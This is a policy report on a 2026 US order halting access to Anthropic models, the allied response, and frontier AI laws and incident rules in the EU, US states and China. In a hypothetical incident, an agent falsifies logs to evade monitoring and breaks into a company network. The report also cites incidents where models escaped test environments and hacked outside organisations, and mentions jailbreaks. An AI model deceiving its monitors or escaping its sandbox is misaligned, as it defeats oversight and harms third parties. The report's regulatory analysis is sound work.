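The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a reason to "build out and diversify", according to the blog Smart AI Trends (2026).

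European politicians who agree on little else called for AI sovereignty. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and two leaders of the nationalist right, Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without models that posed such cybersecurity risks.

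The European Union had a more practical complaint. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The US government may not have had Europe in mind when it issued the order. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. AI Frontiers finds it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included, and used export law because that was the tool it had. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and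 Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment.

This uncertainty about motives does little to reassure allies. A government might avoid a deliberate cut-off by staying on good terms with Washington, but it can do nothing about a dispute between Washington and an American company.

Competitors saw a chance to win customers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and promised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers around the world to use open-weight models.

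### The proposal for trusted partners

At the G7 summit, diplomats discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models despite the restrictions. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post, and the talks were mainly with Lutnick. Partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026). Macron expected progress within weeks.

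Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, and Canada supported the idea, but the lunch where Amodei and Hassabis presented it produced no binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted governments to cooperate on shared standards in return for shared access, perhaps starting with the G7 (Kahn, 2026, Fortune).

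Under Altman's proposal, a country that accepted common safety rules and adopted the agreed tests would get access to the best models, and the United States would have some assurance about how they were used. But partners would need a guarantee that Washington could not withdraw access after they had changed their laws. The European Commission has already ruled out part of the bargain. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

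The trusted-partner scheme had not become an agreement by early July. Anthropic and the administration resumed expanding Project Glasswing, under which the company had planned to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. The EU was still negotiating for access and was using an OpenAI model for cyber defence in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, wanted partners to help design the controls so that they would apply similar standards. In practice, a foreign organisation still needs Anthropic to accept it as a partner, and the Commerce Department can intervene again.

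### Why revocable access encourages substitutes

A customer can have good reason to prepare for a cut-off even if it thinks one is unlikely. Suppose a ministry believes that suddenly losing its AI service would cost it $100 million, and that the chance of this is 2% a year. Its expected loss is $2 million a year, so a fallback that would prevent the loss is worth up to $2 million a year. If a real cut-off leads the ministry to raise its estimate to 10%, the fallback becomes worth up to $10 million a year. American assurances can only partly lower the estimate, because a later administration may not honour them.

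Graylin and Rosenwasser believe that this shift is already under way, but some of their evidence is weak. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so its release the next day is better evidence of good marketing than of a change in demand. They also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a platform that connects developers to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June. Price is a simpler explanation, since Gordon (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 for the same amount of output that cost $50 from Fable 5.

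New spending by allies would be better evidence. Macron's promise counts, and so does a plan by BAE Systems and other companies for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, mentioned in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But the EU presented its technology sovereignty package before the order, and most of the national programmes in the CNAS index are even older, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend.

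### The parallel with GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the best historical example of allies building a substitute for an American service. Europe went ahead with Galileo even after the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, because Washington could still switch the signal off. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that assurances from a single supplier are never fully credible, even between allies. It adds that the problem is worse for AI, because developers also have obligations to their shareholders and creditors.

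The comparison works better for motives than for results. Galileo began offering services in 2016, more than a decade after European governments had approved it. It was still useful because finding a position had not become harder in the meantime. A European model that took ten years to match Fable 5 would be far out of date. A receiver can also use Galileo and GPS at once. A company can similarly switch between AI models, but the spare model may be much less capable.

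Substitutes can also appear when knowledge spreads despite export controls, as it did with encryption in the 1990s. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but academic papers and open-source software spread the techniques anyway, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Open-weight models can spread just as easily once published, but training a new one takes thousands of chips, which developing encryption software did not require.

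These cases suggest that allies will pay for a fallback and use open models where they can, but give no reason to expect that many countries will catch up with the frontier.

### Whether lost revenue restrains Washington

American developers would lose a great deal of money if foreign customers stopped trusting them. Macron argued at the G7 that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. A nationality rule also hurts the developers' own work. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad. AI Frontiers predicted on 19 June that access would return partly for this reason, and access returned less than two weeks later.

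The same pressures did not stop the Commerce Department from sending the letter. Anthropic bore most of the cost, and its relations with the administration were already poor. The department also got the safety changes and promises it wanted before it withdrew the order, so it's unclear how much commercial pressure sped up the withdrawal. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote early on that the administration hoped Fable 5 would return to general use as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

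Revenue therefore seems to do more to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. A country that accepts this reasoning needs a fallback for a few weeks or months, which costs far less than building its own equivalent of Galileo. The harm in June was small because other good models were still available. A government that lost access during a serious cyberattack would be much worse off, even if the outage lasted only 18 days.

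AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could gain leverage by hosting the data centres that American developers need. Anthropic, for example, agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in xAI's Colossus cluster. Hosting such data centres in Europe would give American companies more to lose from a dispute with Europe, but the data centres would still run on American chips, so Washington would also have more to threaten.

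### The case for a power to halt a model

Governments need some way to stop a model after its release, because testing beforehand can't find every fault. Fable 5 went through thousands of hours of tests, but researchers at Amazon still found a way round some of its safeguards within days. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. If such a technique spread while hundreds of millions of people had access to a very capable model, waiting weeks for a hearing could be disastrous. The June order showed that a government can stop a closed model within hours.

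Anthropic, which received the order, objected to it but said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The order also led Anthropic to begin drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Regulators in different countries could use such a scale even if they disagreed about the score at which to act.

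### The case against this use of it

The government published no criteria before or after the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later found that several weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report, which would give the technique a low score on the first part of the draft scale. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't judge who was right, and other developers can't tell what would lead to an order against them.

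Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to reduce the risk. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. The order blocked translation and tax advice as well as anything related to cyberattacks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies. An order could, for example, have required Anthropic to block one kind of request, or set a deadline for a repair and allowed a shutdown only if the company missed it.

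Foreign evaluators had no role in the decision. The British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order gave its findings no weight. Chatham House points out that the ban extended to foreign safety institutes, which weakened the evidence available to everyone. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards after the shutdown and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic does not mention any foreign test in its account of the repair.

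This is a serious problem for efforts to make national safety regimes work together. Without seeing the tests behind either decision, another regulator could not treat the order as evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, or the order's withdrawal as evidence that the model was now safe. RUSI points out that the threshold for government review in an American executive order of 2 June is classified, while the EU's power to evaluate models has a published basis in law. Under a better procedure, allied institutes would receive the evidence in confidence and check the repair. In an emergency, the model could still be shut down immediately, and the institutes would carry out their review afterwards.

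### Open-weight models as a hedge

A government that has downloaded a model can ignore an order like the one in June. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says one attraction of open-source AI is that no country can suddenly ban its use. That is true of a copy on a ministry's own machines, but not of one on an American company's cloud. The Kimi K3 test also showed that downloaded models are weakest as a fallback in cyber security, the field that worried Washington most.

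The hedge came under political pressure within weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the lobbying set off by reports in July that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking it to preserve access to open models with proportionate safeguards. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

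In its letter, the Little Tech Association accepted stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in an adversary country still controls or operates remotely. It opposed such rules for published weights that an American organisation runs itself, provided the foreign developer has no continuing control or access to data. If Washington rejected that distinction and pressed allies to do the same, a country's main model and its fallback could both depend on American policy.

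A government that runs its own copy of an open model is protected from a cut-off, but faults in the model are harder to repair. Anthropic could add its new filter to Fable 5 for every user at once. If researchers found a comparable fault in Kimi K3, its developer could publish a corrected version but could not force anyone to install it, and users could remove the safeguards anyway. Each government with its own copy would have to learn about the fault, judge how serious it was and fix it. Countries that choose open models to avoid depending on Washington will therefore need to share test results and warnings with one another and with the country where the model was made.

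## Frontier AI laws in the European Union, the American states and China

Frontier AI laws set out in advance what a developer has to document, test and report, unlike the US government's June order against Anthropic. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. China regulates generative AI mainly through the services that companies offer to its public. A large developer could soon owe reports on the same model to authorities in all five places. Much of the work would overlap, but complying with another country's rules does not exempt a developer from any of these laws.

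### Which models and companies the laws cover

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models mainly by how many operations it took to train them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. If a model took at least 10²⁵ operations, they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can apply the stricter requirements to a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if it poses a "systemic risk". According to The Next Web, the law applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

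California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. This threshold is ten times the EU's upper one. All these developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Most other duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York first defined these companies by compute but has since adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

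The tenfold gap affects how many models each regime covers. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest duties would apply to all eighteen or so if their developers offered them in Europe, but the state laws would apply to only the three above 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low, because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

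Many national models fall below both thresholds. SK Telecom planned to use about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train A.X K1, so the company would have at most the basic duties in Europe and none under the three American state laws. This saves smaller national developers a lot of money, but it can leave the home government as the only authority with a reason to test such a model for dangerous capabilities.

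China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, contain no compute threshold. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including small chatbots, but not models, however large, that a company develops and doesn't release to the public. The American laws cover very large models even before their release, but not small chatbots.

### What developers must publish, test and have audited

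A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Morrison Foerster describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical. The developer has to explain which capabilities it would treat as a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The laws don't set a required level of safety. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its framework.

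In the EU, most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that gives companies one way to meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Signatories write a framework, evaluate each model before release and send the AI Office a report on it. They also commit not to go ahead with a model if they judge the remaining risk unacceptable.

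New York's legislature considered a similar limit but removed it from the final text of the RAISE Act. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Under these laws, a state could therefore fine a company for failing to publish its tests, but could not block a model's release over alarming test results.

Illinois has the strictest rule on outside audits. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. California and New York only require developers to disclose how much they used outside assessors.

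The Illinois audit and the outside evaluation under the EU's Code are both independent, but neither could replace the other because they examine different things. Illinois auditors check whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework full of weak tests. Under the EU's Code, outside evaluators test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. These evaluators could find a dangerous capability without ever looking at how the company makes decisions.

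The table compares the main duties. The American columns describe large frontier developers, and the EU column describes models in the upper group.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (framework and audit from 2028) | August 2023 |
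| Who is covered | Models from 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Models above 10²⁶ operations, developer revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Generative AI services for the public |
| Safety framework | Yes, under the Code | Yes, published | Yes, published | Yes, published | Voluntary national framework |
| Risk assessment | Before release, with a report to the AI Office | Summary published with each new model | Same as California | Same as California | Security assessment and filing |
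| Incident reports | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Illegal content promptly, serious cyber incidents within hours |
| Outside check | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of compliance | Official review of the filing |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service, fines under other laws |

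The penalties differ far more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales would risk a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million for a first violation in New York, which may be too small to matter to it. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut both by 90%.

### China's filing and labelling rules

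Under the Interim Measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. China's cybersecurity standards committee outlined the tests in a 2024 technical document. The company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90% of a random sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

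These tests mainly assess what a model tells the public. A 95% refusal rate on forbidden political questions is poor evidence of whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, the kind of risk the American laws cover. A European regulator might learn little from a Chinese filing about the dangers that the AI Act requires developers to assess.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to Western concerns. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But the framework is guidance and doesn't oblige Chinese developers to publish their own safety frameworks or test results. China and the West therefore share some terms for severe risks but have no common form of evidence.

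Chinese and European rules on labelling AI-generated content are surprisingly close. Since September 2025, China has required companies to put visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. Similar duties began in the EU on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes visible labels for deepfakes and machine-readable marks for AI-generated content. If the two sides used compatible marks, platforms in one place could detect AI-generated content from the other. That would help against deception but would not make the underlying models safer.

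Few companies have to follow both Chinese and American rules. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and Chinese authorities can block foreign services that don't comply with the Interim Measures. Chinese developers with customers abroad, such as Alibaba, are the most likely to deal with several regimes at once.

### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose that a large developer offers a model of more than 10²⁶ operations in all five places. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that the model, working as a customer's software agent, falsified its logs to get past the developer's monitoring. It then broke into the network of a Dutch logistics company. Nobody was hurt. The state laws count deception of this kind as a critical safety incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so assume that it does. The developer would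 owe these reports:

| Recipient | Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | 72 hours |
| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | 72 hours |
| EU AI Office | Saturday 6 March | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March | 15 days |
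| Provincial internet regulator in China | Monday 1 March, 1 p.m. | 4 hours, but only for a serious cyber incident affecting the company's network in China |

The four-hour limit comes from China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour to report. A break-in confined to the Netherlands would probably not require a report to Chinese authorities.

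The consequences of the incident could change these dates. If the agent had seriously disrupted a Dutch port, the EU deadline would move forward to Wednesday. If it had put someone in imminent danger, the state laws would require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by Tuesday morning. The American 72-hour period starts only when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened, so a company that spends a week investigating an ambiguous log could argue that the period had not yet started.

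The developer could send largely the same report to all three states on Thursday, twelve days before California's deadline. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical incident and a short, plain description. The EU's Code requires more, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. The company could start its European report with the state report and add to it. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

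Definitions are a greater obstacle to reuse than formats. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Neither company reported any injuries. The Illinois definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so these incidents would probably not have had to be reported there unless they met the test for deception. In the EU, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests.

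Illinois law lets the authorities send incident reports to the state and federal governments but doesn't mention foreign regulators. The European Union's AI Office would have to learn about an Illinois incident from the developer or the press.

### Equivalence clauses in the state laws

All three state laws let a developer satisfy a state duty by following a federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same procedure in each. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer then declares that it will rely on that document. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal requirements, and breaching them violates state law.

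In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports. A developer could report incidents only to the federal government but would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law. Illinois's clause also covers the framework and the yearly audit, but it is harder to use because the federal rule must require independent audits. A federal law with strict incident reporting but no audits could therefore meet the conditions in California and New York and leave developers' duties in Illinois unchanged.

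Congress has not passed a general AI law, so there are few federal standards for the clauses to apply to. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses also serve as a legal defense, because courts are less likely to find that federal law implicitly displaces a state law that makes room for federal standards. They probably would not protect against an explicit federal ban on state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, contains similar duties for frontier developers but would block state laws on AI development for three years. Developers would then have one set of American rules to follow, and Illinois could lose its audit requirement.

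None of the three enacted state laws accepts compliance with a foreign regime in place of compliance with its own rules. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate international standards, which could bring the frameworks closer to foreign practice, but following such a standard doesn't exempt a developer. The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to certify high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices. This provision for mutual recognition doesn't cover the duties of frontier model developers.

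A separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have gone further. Introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February, it would protect developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they published a safety protocol and test results. As introduced, it would treat a developer with a similar protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements. It would also accept compliance with another state's similar framework. Legislators can therefore write a clause that recognises foreign rules, and a state could adopt one without negotiating a treaty. But this clause is part of a bill that shields developers from liability, which would make it a controversial model.

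### Agreement on duties and disagreement on scope

CSIS compared six American state bills, the EU's Code and two sets of commitments that companies had proposed or signed. It found that all nine call for a safety framework that is at least partly published, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Most also include security measures and whistleblower protections, although New York removed the whistleblower protections from its law.

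The rules differ on which models, risks and harms these duties should cover. American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over the model. The EU's Code adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The three state laws count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person.

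These differences limit how much work a developer can reuse. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is relevant under EU, California and New York law, but testing for mass manipulation is relevant only under EU law. An American company can leave out the manipulation test and still comply fully at home. Developers can therefore reuse work done for the broader EU rules under the narrower American ones more easily than the other way round.

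CSIS attributes the similarity between EU and American rules to the same companies, researchers and campaigners taking part on both sides of the Atlantic, rather than to the EU exporting its rules. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's SB 1047 and then led work on risk mitigation for the EU's Code. This explanation is plausible, and it also suggests why the agreement may not extend beyond Europe and the United States. The "emerging global baseline" that CSIS describes is transatlantic, since its comparison does not include Chinese rules and, as it notes, the Global South had hardly any voice in the process.

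Two regulators could also accept each other's documents and still have little idea whether a model was safe, because companies may not do the documented work well. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, another safety organisation, gave the best company a score of 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

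### How companies connect the regimes themselves

Developers can save money by writing one set of documents for several regulators. OpenAI has mapped a single safety document to the requirements of two regimes. The state laws encourage this reuse by letting a developer meet their transparency requirements with the "system card" it already publishes with a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises companies to start from the material they prepared for California or New York.

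Some of the pressure for similar laws comes from the companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared template of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI has an interest in one moderate set of rules instead of fifty different ones, but its support for a common format also helps regulators, who would otherwise have to negotiate that format themselves.

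The weakness of this kind of interoperability is that the company decides whether its document meets both sets of rules, and neither regulator has to agree. After the incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

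Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that regulators could make shared documents more useful by agreeing on the minimum contents of an evaluation report. Each report would state the exact version of the model, how much access the evaluators had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a European evaluation met its own standard without repeating the evaluation. This is the second grade of interoperability, in which authorities share evidence but make their own decisions. This approach would depend on unfinished technical standards for testing.

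Christoph also notes that countries that import AI have good reason to reuse European evidence, because it saves them the cost of producing their own. A country with industrial ambitions, however, may prefer to require domestic tests, even at a higher cost, to train its own evaluators. South Korea or India could reasonably do this. As more countries build their own testing capacity, more people will be able to judge foreign evidence, but governments may be less willing to rely on it.

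### What the EU can enforce

The EU's leverage over AI developers comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. The EU makes neither the leading models nor the chips that run them, and the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the machines used to make the most advanced chips is poorly suited to setting safety rules.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, demand documents, evaluate the models, require changes and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission can also interview employees and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These powers cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek as well as American ones.

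The Commission began using its new AI powers within weeks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questionnaires to companies around the world, mostly about safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the AI Act's panel of scientists that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models. They covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

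The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' answers. The Commission wants to know, among other things, whether the summer's attacks affected any organisations in the EU.

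The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiry raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. The companies can argue that the exemption is meant for unreleased models in a laboratory. The Commission's best reply is that the same law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks that arise from "the development" of those models, not just from their release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

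If the exemption covers the incidents, the EU's broader law would have a gap that the narrower American laws do not. New York and Illinois explicitly require large developers to manage risks from the internal use of their models and to send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. The AI Office would have good reason to ask for the same summaries.

Threatening to restrict market access also has limits. If the Commission blocked a leading American model, European companies and hospitals would lose it, much as they did in June, so developers may doubt that the Commission would do this except in an emergency. A developer could also release its best models later in Europe or not at all, and the EU has already had to negotiate for access to Mythos. Fines and demands for documents are more credible because they don't take the model away from anyone. The EU is therefore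 better placed to find out what developers are doing than to decide which models they release.

### American pressure and the Digital Omnibus

The Trump administration regards many European digital rules as an attack on American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. That fine was under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, but a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same response.

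The US government could threaten the EU with restrictions on chips and AI models as well as with tariffs. The EU's planned gigafactories need hundreds of thousands of American chips, and its companies use American models every day. There is no public evidence that the US government has offered or withheld chips to change how the EU enforces the AI Act. But the Commission has to consider the possibility, because the H20 deal showed that the US government was willing to trade chip controls for concessions on other matters. Dependence on chips could therefore weaken a safety regime even if nobody mentioned chips in the negotiations.

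So far the pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission sent its questionnaires and requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after Trump's warning. But requests for information are a small burden on a company, and the Commission has yet to announce a fine against a frontier developer under the AI Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to set the tone for years, and the decision on formal investigations falls within that period.

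The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, is better evidence of late technical standards in Europe than of an EU retreat from regulating frontier models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The package also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

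A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the Omnibus does. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the AI Office would benefit from using good foreign tests instead of repeating them, and it has more reason than most regulators to work out which ones it can trust.

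## Joint testing and common technical standards

A small regulator such as the AI Office can rely on a foreign test only if it knows how the testers ran it and whether another laboratory would get a similar result. Government testing bodies have worked together on this problem since November 2024, when Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China is not a member. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

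### Why the network changed its name

Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) reported that the network's first agenda covered AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models and risk assessments for advanced systems. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025.

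The network's new name commits members to less. Two governments can agree on how to measure whether a model can break into a company's network while disagreeing about whether anyone should release it. The narrower aim probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, says it wants the network's technical practices to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The last aim makes Chinese membership unlikely and gives countries that want good relations with both the US and China a reason to ask how neutral the methods are.

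The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator at the same time. It organises the members' work and leads the drafting of shared guidance, but it can't overrule another institute or approve a model on the others' behalf. The United States kept a good deal of influence, since CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and the network's later guidance builds on an American draft.

### Three exercises and a shrinking American role

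The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise as of October 2026.

| Results published | Leaders | Models | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Joint leader, ran tests |
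| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cyber) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, cyber skills | Comments on the cyber analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and leaks), United Kingdom (cyber) | Unnamed open and closed models | AI agents in nine languages, cyber skills | None |

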